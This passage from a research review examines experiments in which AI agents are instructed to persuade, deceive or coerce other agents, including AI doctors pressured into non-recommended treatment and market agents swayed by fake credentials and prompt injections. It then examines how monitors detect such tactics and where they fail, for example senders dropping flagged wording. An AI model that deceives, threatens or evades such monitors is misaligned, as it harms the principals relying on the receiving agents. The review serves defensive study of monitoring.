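The instruction to coerce raised approvals by 5.9 points and the share of conversations containing a threat by 61.6 points. Dividing the first figure by the second puts the effect of a threat at just under 10 points, but this assumes that the instruction works only through threats. Agents told to coerce won more approvals than baseline senders even when they made no threat, and adjusting for this lowers the estimate to about 6 points. The estimates for deception and persuasion are more robust, at about 36 and 20 points after the same adjustments.

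All of these estimates may also partly reflect the effect of asking again, whatever the wording. Baseline conversations ended at the reviewer's first decision, but senders told to win could continue after a rejection until the eighth turn. By the reviewer's first reply, persuasion had added only 1.5 points, deception 5 and coercion less than 1. Two-thirds of the approvals under persuasion came later. Repeated asking probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because coercers had the same extra turns and still won no more approvals than baseline senders in the data protection cases.

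The setting limits how well the results apply to real workplaces. Reviewers ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off, while senders could reason before writing. Six professionals consulted about the data protection scenario recognised the pressure on compliance staff as realistic, but thought it unlikely that anyone would knowingly submit a proposal that broke the rules. None of the organisations they described had automated the review. The experiment measures what senders can do when instructed, which may be far more than they usually try.

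### Meeting slots and research directions

In the scheduling scenario, neither agent can overrule the other, and each sees only its own principal's calendar of eight one-hour slots. Each principal's favourite slot is already booked on the other's calendar, and exactly one slot suits both. The sender's instructions again made a large difference.

| Sender's instruction | Sender's favourite slot | Another slot that suited the sender's principal | No meeting |
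|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate fairly | 3% | 97% | 0% |
| Persuade | 36% | 29% | 35% |
| Deceive | 70% | 17% | 13% |
| Coerce | 54% | 2% | 45% |

Smith and colleagues gave the sender 1 point for its favourite slot, half a point for another suitable one and nothing for a bad slot or no meeting. Persuaders averaged 0.51, the same as fair negotiators, because the slots they won made up for the meetings they lost. Deceivers averaged 0.78. (Coercers averaged 0.54, but by mistake they had only eight messages instead of twelve, so more of their negotiations ran out of time.)

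In 71% of the persuasion conversations, the receiving agent's principal either had to give up a booked hour or got no meeting at all, compared with 3% when the sender negotiated fairly. The average of 0.51 understates this harm. Some of the harm may have come from stubbornness, since persuaders were also instructed to hold out for the favourite slot. A sender that keeps proposing the same time may use no tactic that a monitor could label.

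In the research scenario, target agents changed direction 21 percentage points more often when the other agent had a hidden instruction to draw them away from their line of work. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each raised the rate by more than 60 points when the target was Sonnet 4.6, whereas GPT-5.4 mini had no clear effect on any target. Invented facts were rare. The influence took time. In a small pilot with one pair of models, 3 of 15 targets (20%) changed direction within 8 turns, compared with 64% of 207 targets within 16 turns.

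### How much of the effect belongs to the tactics

The persuasion condition comes closest to testing the tactics in premise 2, but 57% of its conversations contained forbidden false claims, and those conversations accounted for 62% of its approvals. The published totals imply that reviewers approved about 30% of the persuasion conversations with a false claim and 24% of those without one. Both rates are well above the 8% baseline, which fits the finding that the effect hardly shrinks when conversations with false claims are left out.

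An agent can evidently talk a reviewer into a bad decision without saying anything that the documents contradict. The clearest case is GPT-5.4, which made false claims in only 13% of its persuasion conversations but won approval in 31%. More than three-quarters of those approvals involved no false claim. Grok 4.20 made false claims in 81% of its conversations and won approval in 15%.

That still doesn't show which tactic works. Besides appeals to authority, the graders found commitment (the principle behind foot-in-the-door) in 38% of the persuasion conversations and scarcity (the principle behind deadlines) in 11%. Senders often combined several techniques with ordinary argument, and the researchers did not remove one technique at a time to see what changed. In the scheduling scenario, conversations containing most of the persuasion techniques ended worse for the sender than the baseline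 did, but this may only mean that senders try more techniques on receivers that resist.

The effect of threats is easier to judge, because models differed widely in how often they made them. Kimi K2.6 made threats in 98% of its coercion conversations and Claude Opus 4.6 in almost none, yet reviewers approved 18% of proposals from each. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 made threats in every conversation and had lower approval rates than either.

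### Fake credentials and fast offers

Bansal and colleagues tested tactics one at a time in a simulated market, where customers' agents looked for a restaurant or building contractor that met certain requirements at the lowest price. The researchers rewrote some businesses' descriptions to include a tactic and counted how many payments those businesses received. One version included fake credentials, such as a Michelin listing. Another included a claim of 50,000 satisfied customers, and a third included a warning about food poisoning at nearby competitors. The other two contained prompt injections.

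These experiments date from October 2025, and the models have since been superseded. The strongest models mostly ignored fake credentials, invented popularity and scare stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed virtually no response to any tactic, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed little, although a strong prompt injection did affect Gemini in the restaurant market. Two weaker models, the small open models GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, paid a business more often when it displayed fake credentials or invented reviews. Prompt injections often captured all of the payments from vulnerable models.

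This is the most direct evidence for premise 2 about authority claims, and it supports the premise only for weaker receivers. The customer's agent read the fake credentials in listings in its search results, before exchanging any messages with the business. A monitor that checks only the messages between the two agents might miss them.

Timing had a much larger effect in these experiments. Depending on the model and the market, agents accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, typically 10 to 30 times as often as the third. The effect was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. It chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%, a ratio of 4.5 to 1. Sonnet 4.5, which resisted every tactic, took the first offer every time in some conditions.

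Agents also did worse when they had more options. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' benefit from their purchases fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the two weaknesses compound each other, because an agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to receive a poor offer first. A seller could exploit either weakness without manipulative language, by answering instantly or by registering the same business under many names.

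### Five kinds of pressure on an AI doctor

A third experiment moves the question to medicine and puts an AI agent in the role of a human being. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SycoEval-EM*, had an AI patient ask an AI doctor for treatment that medical guidelines advise against: a CT scan for an ordinary migraine, antibiotics for a viral sinus infection, or opioids for a strained back. The doctor had the relevant guideline in its instructions. The patient never accepted a refusal and kept asking for ten exchanges, using one of five tactics:

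| Tactic | What the patient does | Conversations in which the doctor gave in |
|---|---|---|
| Citation pressure | Refers to supposed studies | 39.3% |
| Emotional fear | Dwells on catastrophic possibilities | 36.1% |
| Anecdote | Says that friends or other doctors found it normal | 35.8% |
| Persistence and challenge | Demands the treatment and questions the doctor's judgement | 35.4% |
| Preemptive assertion | Treats the treatment as already decided | 35.1% |

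The most and least successful tactics differed by only about four points, and no difference between any two tactics was statistically significant. Which model played the doctor mattered far more. Across 19 models and 1,425 conversations, Mistral Medium 3.1 gave in every time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3 Mini never did. Differences between models accounted for about 64% of the variation that the tactic and the medical complaint did not explain. Two physicians who read 95 of the conversations agreed almost perfectly with the AI judges about which doctors had given in, with kappas of 0.94 and 0.96.

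The five tactics may have produced similar results because they are equally effective, or because the wording hardly matters and the doctors gave way to someone who asked ten times. Peng and colleagues had no comparison patient who repeated the request without any tactic, so their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. The second would fit the slow build-up of approvals that Smith and colleagues observed. It would also make a monitor that labels tactics less useful, because a sender could drop the flagged phrases and still be as persuasive.

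The experiment may have missed smaller differences. Citing studies multiplied the odds of the doctor giving in by 1.16 compared with anecdotes, but the margin of error ran from 0.81 to 1.69. For opioids, citing studies worked in 35% of conversations and fear in 22%, while for CT scans fear did better, at 51%. Each of these percentages comes from 95 conversations, so the pattern could be due to chance. If it is real, how well a tactic works depends on the request, and fear may work better for requests that the doctor's model treats as fairly harmless.

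### Which receivers need a monitor

Peng and colleagues found no consistent tendency for newer and more capable models to resist manipulation, although the market experiment suggests one. GPT-5 mini gave in to 47% of the patients, whereas GPT-4.1 nano, a small model from an earlier series, gave in to 9%. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave in to 36%, even though fake restaurant credentials barely affected it.

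A receiver's resistance on one task also doesn't reliably predict its resistance on another. GPT-5 refused every request for opioids and antibiotics but agreed to 52% of the requests for CT scans. Smith and colleagues found the same for reviewers. The table gives the change in approvals in percentage points, averaged over the six senders and counting every conversation, with persuasion first and deception second.

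| Reviewer | Data protection | Code | Research report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −3 / −2 | +23 / +30 | +6 / +12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +23 / +53 | +34 / +41 | +16 / +20 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +28 / +60 | +25 / +23 | +9 / +10 |

Anyone who had tested Sonnet 4.6 only on data protection would have concluded that it needed no protection from other agents. It held firm there but gave way in code review, and its instructions don't obviously explain the difference. The data protection policy was the looser of the two, telling reviewers to interpret the rules reasonably, while the code review policy explicitly said that urgency and business pressure were irrelevant to how serious a flaw is.

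These differences determine how many bad decisions a correct flag prevents. In the invented marketplace with 1,000 conversations, the monitor caught 16 of the 20 manipulative ones and raised 49 false alarms. If manipulation raises the chance of a bad decision by 31 percentage points, as deception did on average, stopping those 16 conversations prevents about five bad decisions. If the receiving agent responds as Sonnet did on data protection, stopping them prevents none, and there are still 49 false alarms. An operator therefore has good reason to test its own agent on its own task, with and without pressure, before paying for a monitor.

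### Which messages deserve attention

Threats are probably the easiest tactic to recognise, but they are also the tactic receivers handle best without help. When reviewers rejected a proposal after a threat, they named the coercion in 80% of cases and said in 77% that it had no bearing on their decision. Flagging threats may still be useful for deciding whether to ban a sender.

False claims deserve more attention, because deception had the largest effect in the approval and scheduling scenarios. In the data protection cases, reviewers approved 48% of the deception conversations that contained a false claim and 16% of those that did not. The senders chose when to lie, so the lies may not account for the whole gap. Catching false claims requires checking them against documents, which a monitor that only recognises persuasive wording cannot do.

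Checking for contradictions isn't enough either. In code review, approval rates were almost the same with a false claim (48%) and without one (44%). Of 30 approvals examined from conversations without a false claim, 24 rested partly on the sender's uncheckable statements about how the company ran its software. A monitor could ask for evidence whenever a decision rests on such a statement, even if nothing suggests the statement is false.

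None of the three experiments separately measures the effect of foot-in-the-door or invented deadlines, so the case for monitoring them rests mostly on research with people. Repeated requests after a refusal look at least as promising to monitor. A simple program could count them without having to decide what counts as a tactic, but honest negotiators also ask again after a refusal, and none of these studies tested such a counter.

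These experiments contain several examples of harmful influence that involves no manipulation tactic, though there is no single figure for how much harmful influence is of this kind. A sender can refuse to move from its preferred meeting time, choose which true results to publish, or make its offer a second before everyone else. A marketplace could remove the advantage of the fastest offer by holding all offers until a set time, without judging their content.

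## How accurately classifiers label tactics

A monitor for manipulation tactics has to judge the wording of every message. Premise 3 is that it finds most of the tactics and seldom reports one that is not there. Researchers test claims like this by asking people to check a classifier's labels. In the largest such check on conversations between AI agents, people disagreed with each other more often than with the classifier, so it is not obvious what counts as an accurate label.

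### Prompted models, fine-tuned models and probes

Suppose a monitor reads a sentence from the sale of the computer screens: "You've already gone with this model, so shall I put through the other eighteen, with three-year cover?" There are three common ways to build the classifier that labels it.

The simplest approach is to prompt a general-purpose language model. The operator writes a definition of each tactic, adds a few examples, and sends them to the model along with the conversation. The model can return a label, the words that triggered it and a short explanation. This requires no training data, and the operator can change a definition in minutes. Smith and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 this way in their experiments, with separate graders for persuasion, coercion and false claims. The drawback is cost, because a large model has to reread the conversation for every classification.

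Fine-tuning takes a smaller model that has already learned a language and trains it further on examples people have labelled. In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model that reads text but does not write it, to detect propaganda techniques such as name-calling and appeals to fear. They trained one classifier per technique. Each classifier estimates the probability that a sentence uses its technique, and the researchers counted the technique as present only at 0.90 or above, to limit false alarms.

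A fine-tuned classifier takes little compute to run but needs labelled examples, which are scarce for rare tactics. The news articles that Jose and colleagues used were labelled for 18 techniques, some with as few as 15 examples, so they kept six of the most common. They also left out repetition, because a classifier that reads one sentence at a time cannot tell that a phrase has come up before. Such a classifier would also miss foot-in-the-door, because it cannot connect a request to the smaller one that came before it.

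A probe works on the internal state of a language model. As the model processes a message, it represents each word as a long list of numbers, called activations. The probe turns those numbers into a score, usually with a simple formula:

score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w and b are weights fitted to labelled examples, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. The receiving agent's model has to process the message anyway, so a probe on that model adds almost no computation and can produce a score after every word. But the operator needs access to the model's internals, which companies that sell access to a model seldom provide, and the score comes without a quotation or a reason. The accuracy figures below all come from prompted or fine-tuned models, but a probe would learn from the same kind of human labels, so problems with those labels would affect it too.

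### 247 people check the labels

Smith and colleagues recruited 247 people through Prolific, a platform for paid online research, to check the graders on 300 conversations from the approval and scheduling scenarios. Of these conversations, 53 had two raters. Each conversation took 10 to 40 minutes.

In the first part, annotators read the conversation without seeing the grader's answers, then answered up to four yes-or-no questions about whether the sender had pushed beyond a neutral presentation, made a threat, refused an instruction or changed the proposal. In the second part, they saw each passage the grader had flagged, with its label and a definition, and said whether the label was correct.

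| | Annotator compared with grader | Two annotators compared |
|---|---|---|
| All four questions | 75% agreement, kappa 0.45 | 68% agreement, kappa 0.27 |
| Did the sender push beyond a neutral presentation? | 75%, kappa 0.47 | 58%, kappa 0.17 |
| Did the sender make a threat? | 82%, kappa 0.53 | 77%, kappa 0.39 |
| Persuasion labels | 76% judged correct | 75%, kappa 0.19 |
| Coercion labels | 83% judged correct | 77%, kappa 0.29 |
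| False-claim labels | 85% judged correct | 77%, kappa 0.01 |

Two annotators agreed only slightly more often than chance on whether a sender had pushed at all, even though they had a list of what counted as pushing. But when two annotators did give the same answer, the grader matched it 91% of the time across both parts.

The persuasion labels had an estimated precision of 76%, meaning that annotators judged about one in four to be wrong. Precision would probably be lower for a monitor in ordinary use, because many of these senders were instructed to win and tactics were common. The check does not measure recall for individual tactics, because annotators judged only the passages that the grader had flagged and did not look for tactics it had missed. It therefore does not test half of premise 3, that a monitor finds most of the tactics.

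### Foot-in-the-door, deadlines and false claims

Annotators rejected about a third of the passages that the grader had labelled as commitment, manipulation or "social engineering" (appeals to group identity and peer pressure), compared with about a fifth for the other five techniques combined, which included authority and scarcity.

To find out why, the researchers read 48 of the disagreements from both parts of the task. In 12 of them, the grader had misapplied its rules, and six of those involved threats or punishments that it had labelled as persuasion. Almost all of the other 36 came from ambiguous instructions. The grader tended to follow its examples, which were somewhat broader than the definitions, while the annotators saw both and tended to follow the definitions.

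The definition of commitment, the closest label to foot-in-the-door, requires the sender to win agreement to something small and harmless and then treat the real request as the same kind of step. But the grader also applied the label to statements such as "you already classified ...", in which the sender reminds a reviewer of the reviewer's own earlier finding without making a small request first. A monitor built on this grader would probably flag "You've already gone with this model" whether or not the trial order had been a ploy. It might also flag a buyer's agent for reminding the seller of a price they had agreed on.

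Smith and colleagues class manufactured time pressure as coercion but did not score it, so one of the most detailed schemes for labelling influence between agents has no measured accuracy for the technique closest to false urgency. They gave one explanation for all the techniques they left out, which was that these were unrealistic in their scenarios or too hard to tell apart reliably. Deadlines are certainly easy to mislabel. The annotators' instructions counted stressing that a request is time-limited as scarcity, and invoking business urgency as pushing beyond a neutral presentation. They counted deadlines and urgency as coercion only if the sender threatened some harm of its own.

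The false-claim grader comes closer to what a buyer would want, because it checked the sender's statements against the scenario's documents. The researchers audited 104 conversations and found that 23% of its flags were wrong. For example, it had flagged agents for repeating a document they had been given or text that a tool had returned. The researchers then removed five common types of error, which made up 5,843 of the 91,114 findings. A monitor in a real market would seldom have such a complete set of documents to check against.

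### A better result, and how annotators reached it

Accuracy was higher in a second test on messages between AI agents. In *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), agents on a simulated social network try to persuade other agents to support a policy, such as banning the sale of new petrol cars by 2035. GPT-5-mini labelled each of Cialdini's six principles as present or absent in the persuaders' messages. Two annotators checked the labels on 50 messages, making 600 judgements in all, and found 87.3% correct. The figure was 90% for commitment, 90% for authority and 89% for scarcity.

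These percentages include correct reports that a principle was absent. Scarcity was rare in the messages, so its 89% probably consists mostly of such reports. But when the classifier reported a principle as present, it was right 86.2% of the time. If we treat the annotators' corrections as the true labels, the published figures imply a kappa of about 0.74, far above the 0.45 in the approval and scheduling scenarios.

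Part of the gap probably exists because the annotators saw the classifier's verdict, a badge reading "present" or "absent", before they gave their own. Accepting a plausible answer is easier than coming up with one. The 0.45 comes from people who answered without seeing the grader's verdict.

"Commitment" also seems to have had a looser meaning. GPT-5-mini found it in about three-quarters of the persuaders' messages, while Smith and colleagues' grader found it in 38% of persuasion conversations. The two studies differ in their senders and tasks, but a label applied to three in four messages can hardly single out foot-in-the-door. An operator reading only the scores would conclude that the second classifier was better at detecting it.

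### 95% agreement with a kappa of 0.12

Raw agreement is especially misleading when a label is rare. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories about the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the assassination of Charlie Kirk. GPT-4o then labelled the chatbot's sentences with seven strategies, such as building rapport and pointing to credible sources. To check the labels, 9 to 11 people coded each of 300 sentences. GPT-4o agreed with the majority 91.75% of the time, but kappa was 0.62.

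That is a good overall result, but it hides large differences between labels. For one of them, the 300 sentences divide like this:

| | Majority applied the label | Majority did not |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o applied the label** | 1 | 14 |
| **GPT-4o did not** | 0 | 285 |

GPT-4o and the majority agree on 286 sentences, or 95.3%. But the majority used the label once and GPT-4o used it 15 times, so they would have agreed on nearly as many by chance:

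p_e = (1/300 × 15/300) + (299/300 × 285/300) ≈ 0.9470

κ = (0.9533 − 0.9470) / (1 − 0.9470) ≈ 0.12

A program that never applied the label would have agreed with the majority on 299 of 300 sentences, but its kappa would be 0. GPT-4o's precision on this label is 1 in 15, or about 7%. Its recall is 100%, but the majority applied the label to only one sentence.

Invented deadlines may well be rare in ordinary traffic between agents. If so, a monitor that a vendor advertises as "95% accurate" could still miss most of them, or most of its alerts for them could be false. A buyer should ask for the precision and recall for each tactic, and for the number of real cases behind each figure.

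### Whole articles and single techniques

Scores vary greatly between studies, and comparing two of them helps explain why. Jose and colleagues had GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small 3 write propaganda and neutral news articles, and three experts checked the team's classifiers on 200 of Llama's articles. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith and colleagues labelled a chatbot's tactics for the people talking to it. Before settling on a design, they tried a prompted classifier that had to infer the chatbot's tactics and hidden incentives from the text alone. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies for comparison.

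| What was labelled | Kappa between two people | Kappa between classifier and person |
|---|---|---|
| Articles: propaganda or not | 0.81 to 0.85 | 0.86 to 0.97 |
| Articles: amount of loaded language | 0.66 to 0.77 | 0.70 to 0.75 |
| Articles: amount of appeal to fear | 0.77 to 0.78 | 0.45 to 0.52 |
| Articles: amount of doubt-casting | 0.30 to 0.46 | 0.03 to 0.37 |
| Chatbot replies: tactics and incentives | 0.35 to 0.49 | 0.01 to 0.11 |

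(For the amounts, Jose and colleagues used a weighted kappa, which penalises large differences in counts more than small ones.)

Propaganda was easy to recognise in whole articles partly because the researchers had made it distinctive. In their prompts, they asked for propaganda with an extreme viewpoint, a passionate and urgent tone and no opposing views, and for neutral articles that were objective and presented every viewpoint evenly. An article also contains dozens of sentences, so a classifier can miss several cues and still label it correctly. A seller's agent that wanted to mislead a buyer would have no reason to write in this propaganda style, and its message might be two sentences long.

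Even in this favourable setting, the classifier flagged 14% of Llama's neutral articles and about 25% of Mistral's as propaganda, but none of GPT-4o's. Some of the flagged articles may have been slanted. The mistakes made by classifiers for single techniques are easier to diagnose, because these classifiers flagged words regardless of context. One labelled "praying for our state following the earthquake" as flag-waving, an appeal to national or group feeling, and another labelled a report that raw sugar prices were "languishing" as loaded language. A monitor that ignored context in the same way would flag routine mentions of deadlines as manipulation.

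The experts agreed well with each other on appeal to fear, at 0.77 to 0.78, but the classifier agreed with them much less. Human disagreement therefore doesn't explain its poor result. The classifier failed to draw distinctions that people could, such as between fear-mongering and a factual report about earthquake risk. People disagreed more about doubt-casting, and the classifier did even worse, so the researchers dropped that technique from their analysis.

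The chatbot pilot had both problems. The two researchers agreed only moderately on 100 replies, and the classifier barely agreed with either of them. Its task was also harder because the chatbot had instructions never to reveal that it had an agenda, so a reader could only guess at the hidden incentive. The DISARM team gave up on the classifier after this pilot. Another prompt or a stronger model might have done better, as Smith and colleagues' prompted graders did on conversations between agents. Still, the pilot suggests that a good score on one set of labels may not carry over to another.

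### Catching more by flagging more

Before studies of AI agents, the usual benchmark was *MentalManip* (2024), a set of about 4,000 conversations between two people, labelled for manipulation. It distinguishes 11 techniques, including feigning innocence, playing the victim and brandishing anger, but none of the three tactics that concern a purchasing agent. *MentalManip* reports an accuracy of 76.8% for a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters.

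Abdidizaji, Kowsher and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Detection of Implicit Influential Patterns in Conversations via Data Augmentation*, raised this to 82.6% with a model less than a quarter of the size. They had another language model read each conversation ten times and pick out the manipulative lines. Then they trained their classifier to find those lines before training it to classify the whole conversation. Naming the techniques remained much harder. Their best accuracy was 35.7%, with 11 possible labels and sometimes several in one conversation.

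The 82.6% accuracy is only about 14 percentage points higher than a program would get by flagging every conversation, because about 69% of them are manipulative. The figure also comes from a version of the dataset that includes only conversations on which every annotator agreed. The best accuracy was 78.6% on a version that settles disagreements by majority vote and so, like real traffic, includes disputed conversations.

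Abdidizaji and colleagues also report precision and recall, from which we can work out the false positive rate:

false positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision × base rate / (1 − base rate)

The classifier with 82.6% accuracy detects 89% of manipulative conversations but also flags about 30% of non-manipulative ones.

In the study, researchers prompted a very small model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, without training it. Given only a conversation, the model missed about 96% of the manipulative conversations and wrongly flagged about 3% of the innocent ones. When the researchers added two manipulative and two innocent labelled examples to the prompt, it missed only 9% of the manipulative conversations but wrongly flagged about 84% of the innocent ones. The miss rate fell mostly because the model went from flagging almost nothing to flagging almost everything.

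The same trade-off applies to a classifier that returns a graded score instead of a yes or no, but its operator can choose the balance by setting a threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.50 would catch more tactics but also raise more false alarms. A reported drop in missed tactics therefore means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold. A better classifier misses fewer tactics without flagging more innocent messages, and the fine-tuned classifiers came closer to this than the prompted ones.

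### Accuracy when people disagree

A classifier cannot get a perfect score against annotators who make mistakes, even if it makes none itself. A simple model shows how much this matters for the conversations between agents. Suppose that each yes-or-no question has a right answer, that every annotator finds it with the same probability a, and that their mistakes are independent. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happened 68% of the time:

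a² + (1 − a)² = 0.68, so a = 0.80

If the grader is right with probability g, it agrees with an annotator in the same two ways, which happened 75% of the time:

0.80g + 0.20(1 − g) = 0.75, so g ≈ 0.92

Under these assumptions, the grader answered 92% of the questions correctly and a typical annotator 80%. A perfect grader would have agreed with the annotators only 80% of the time, so the observed 75% agreement is close to the maximum. On questions where two annotators agree with each other, the model predicts that the grader will match them about 87% of the time, and the actual figure was 84%.

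The estimate is rough because it is based on only 53 conversations. For the single question about pushing beyond a neutral presentation, the same calculation gives the grader an impossible accuracy of more than 100%. The annotators' and grader's mistakes also may not be independent. For example, if a formal tone makes pressure look like procedure to all of them, they will agree on the wrong label.

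A more basic problem is that measuring accuracy assumes each question has a right answer. Most of the 48 disagreements the researchers read were about how broadly to apply a definition, and a more careful reading would not have resolved them. Training can help annotators agree. When Jose and colleagues' annotators labelled 500 news articles, their kappas started at about 0.6 and rose to about 0.85 after they discussed their disagreements and labelled the articles again. But a different group might have settled on a different convention.

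One way to avoid disagreements between readers is to label the tactic the writer intended to use. The DISARM team replaced its classifier with a chatbot that chose a tactic before writing each reply and an interface that displayed the choice. The developer of a sending agent might similarly identify tactics from the agent's written reasoning. But messages don't always follow the plan. In *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks*, only 72.7% of the principles that persuaders planned to use appeared in their messages. They planned social proof for about 85% of their messages and used it in about half. GPT-5-mini labelled both the plans and the messages, so some of the gap may come from labelling errors. A monitor that relied on the plan would report tactics that the receiving agent never saw.

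Operators can also choose labels that leave less room for interpretation. Annotators agreed more about threats than about pushing beyond a neutral presentation, probably because a threat is more concrete. They would presumably agree even more about whether a message mentions a deadline, but the labels that people and classifiers apply most reliably may also be the least informative about manipulation.

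## Detecting a tactic before the conversation ends

A reviewer with the finished transcript of the screen sale can read "Why not take two as a trial?" in light of the later request to buy eighteen more, but a real-time monitor receives the message before that request has been made. Premise 4 is that the monitor can still reach its verdict in time, in this case before the purchasing agent pays for the eighteen screens.

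### Deciding with only the past to go on

*Conf-Guard* (2026), a method for halting conversations in which a user gradually coaxes a chatbot into breaking its rules, states the problem precisely. After t exchanges, the monitor has those t exchanges and nothing later. Each conversation has a last turn, t*, at which halting is still acceptable, and the goal is

P(the monitor halts by turn t*) ≥ 1 − α

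where α is the risk of halting too late that the operator will accept. A monitor could achieve this by halting every conversation at the start, so it also has to let harmless ones run. Guarantees of this kind also assume that new conversations resemble the labelled ones that set the threshold.

The monitor has to read a chatbot's reply to decide whether to withhold it from the user, so the chatbot must write the reply first. The purchasing agent's payment could work the same way. Its model would write the payment command, and the payment tool would wait for the monitor's approval before carrying it out.

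Deciding early reduces accuracy. In *Evolving and Detecting Multi-Turn Deception using Geometric Signatures* (2026), a classifier was worse at identifying deceptive conversations from their first three turns than from all five. With three turns, only 64% of its flags on test conversations were correct. A live monitor also decides again after every message, so it has more chances to raise a false alarm than a reviewer who judges the transcript once.

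### One message at a time, or the whole history

The simplest live monitor checks each message separately and keeps no record of earlier ones. In the screen sale, it would classify "Why not take two as a trial?" as an ordinary offer. Ten days later, it might flag the reminder that came with the request for eighteen more, but it could not determine how small the earlier order was or who had suggested it. If the seller's agent dropped the reminder and wrote "I can do eighteen at $250 with three-year cover", the message would contain no reference to the trial.

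A monitor that keeps the history can detect that the same seller proposed two screens, got a yes, and then proposed eighteen, which is the pattern that defines foot-in-the-door. It has to keep that history for ten days, though, and the two requests may well be in separate conversations. *EchoGuard* (Kandala, Manchanda and colleagues, 2026) proposes a searchable record of people, events and phrases for finding manipulation that builds up over a relationship between people. The paper describes a planned evaluation but has no results yet.

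Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, define the conversations that a forgetful monitor must miss. The conversation as a whole breaks a policy, yet every turn scores below the threshold when judged alone:

highest score of any turn judged alone < τ, but highest score of any turn judged with its history ≥ θ

*NEXUS* (2026) provides the clearest test of what memory adds, using agents that use tools. It includes 95 sessions that become unsafe over several steps, for example by gradually gaining access to sensitive data, and 25 legitimate ones. Without memory, the monitor caught none of the 95 unsafe steps. It caught all of them once it kept track of the data exposed, the permissions gained, the costs so far and repeated unsafe attempts. It raised no false alarms, but with only 25 legitimate sessions the true false-alarm rate could still be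 around 11%. Because the sessions were written for the study, the result shows that detecting some patterns requires memory, but not how common those patterns are.

Keeping the history does not help much if the monitor combines the information badly. Mishra and colleagues generated 1,200 eight-turn conversations between a user and a chatbot, pairing each harmful one with a harmless one on a similar topic. They measured performance as the probability that a random harmful conversation scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A weighted sum of three warning signs, all computed from the history, reached only 0.60. One sign was the amount of information disclosed about people and places, and harmless conversations about Marie Curie and Alan Turing triggered it more than harmful ones about fictional targets. A small neural network trained on the sequence of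 signs reached 0.99, but its training and test conversations came from the same templates, which probably made the task easier than monitoring real traffic.

### A running score over six messages

A monitor can combine evidence by keeping a running score. Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026), in *HRGuard*, use this rule:

new score = max(0, 0.85 × old score + evidence in the latest message)

Old evidence fades by 15% with each message. The monitor flags the conversation when the score reaches 6, or when a single message contributes 5 or more. (Evidence can be negative, for example when an assistant refuses a harmful request, so the rule stops the score at zero.)

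This example applies the rule to two sellers' agents, using invented evidence points. Both send the same first four messages, and then only one mentions a deadline.

| Message | Evidence, seller A | Score, seller A | Evidence, seller B | Score, seller B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Offers the screen at $230 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 2. Suggests two as a trial | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 3. "You've already gone with this model", and asks for eighteen more | 3 | 3.85 | 3 | 3.85 |
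| 4. Cites an ergonomics adviser | 2 | 5.27 | 2 | 5.27 |
| 5. A: "This price ends at five o'clock today." B: answers a question about delivery | 2 | 6.48 | 0 | 4.48 |
| 6. A: asks for payment before five. B: asks for payment | 1 | 6.51 | 0 | 3.81 |

Suppose seller A is dishonest and seller B is honest. With a threshold of 6, the monitor flags only A, at message 5, just before the request for payment. With a threshold of 5, it flags A at message 4 but also flags B. With a threshold of 7, it flags neither. No threshold can distinguish the two sellers before message 5, because until then they have written the same words. To distinguish them earlier, the monitor would need information from outside the messages.

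Message 3 gets its three points only if the scorer has also read message 2, so the monitor needs to store the text as well as the score. The choice between fading evidence by message and by day also needs care. Here evidence fades by 15% per message, so the trial offer loses 15% of its weight during the ten-day gap. If evidence faded by 15% a day, the offer would lose 80%.

Mishra and colleagues measured a similar trade-off in two versions of their neural network. One raised its first flag with an average of 1.8 of the eight turns remaining and flagged under 1% of harmless conversations. The other, trained to ignore differences between types of attack, raised its first flag with 3.7 turns remaining but also flagged 29% of harmless conversations. Some warning signs cannot appear early. One of their three signs is a falling rate of refusals, and they calculate that detecting it takes at least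 as many turns as the window over which the monitor measures the trend. Their default window is six turns, the full length of the screen sale.

Tan and colleagues tested their rule on 1,000 five-turn conversations in which people asked an AI assistant about relationships. Half wanted help with manipulating someone and half wanted help with resisting manipulation. When the monitor checked the assistant's replies, it usually stepped in around turn 2. But versions without the running total triggered about as often, probably because the would-be manipulators soon made a request that was enough by itself to raise a flag. The experiment therefore shows that a monitor can step in early when the evidence is blatant, but provides little evidence about whether adding up weak signs works. In the main test, the monitor also knew which users were the potential victims and didn't block them. Without that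 information, it wrongly blocked 5% to 8% of them.

### What a monitor may read

Some of the information missing from the messages exists elsewhere, though not always where the monitor's operator can get it.

| Material | What it could reveal in the screen sale | Who normally has it |
|---|---|---|
| Messages in both directions | The trial, the reminder, the adviser and the deadline | Both sides, and the marketplace if there is one |
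| The purchasing agent's instructions, records and pending actions | Nobody asked for three-year cover, and the trial screens have not arrived | The buyer |
| The sending agent's instructions and private reasoning | The agent made up the deadline | The seller and the agent's developer |

The most useful thing the buyer can add to the monitor is its own records. If a delivery record shows that the two trial screens never arrived, the monitor could score message 3 at five points instead of three and flag it immediately.

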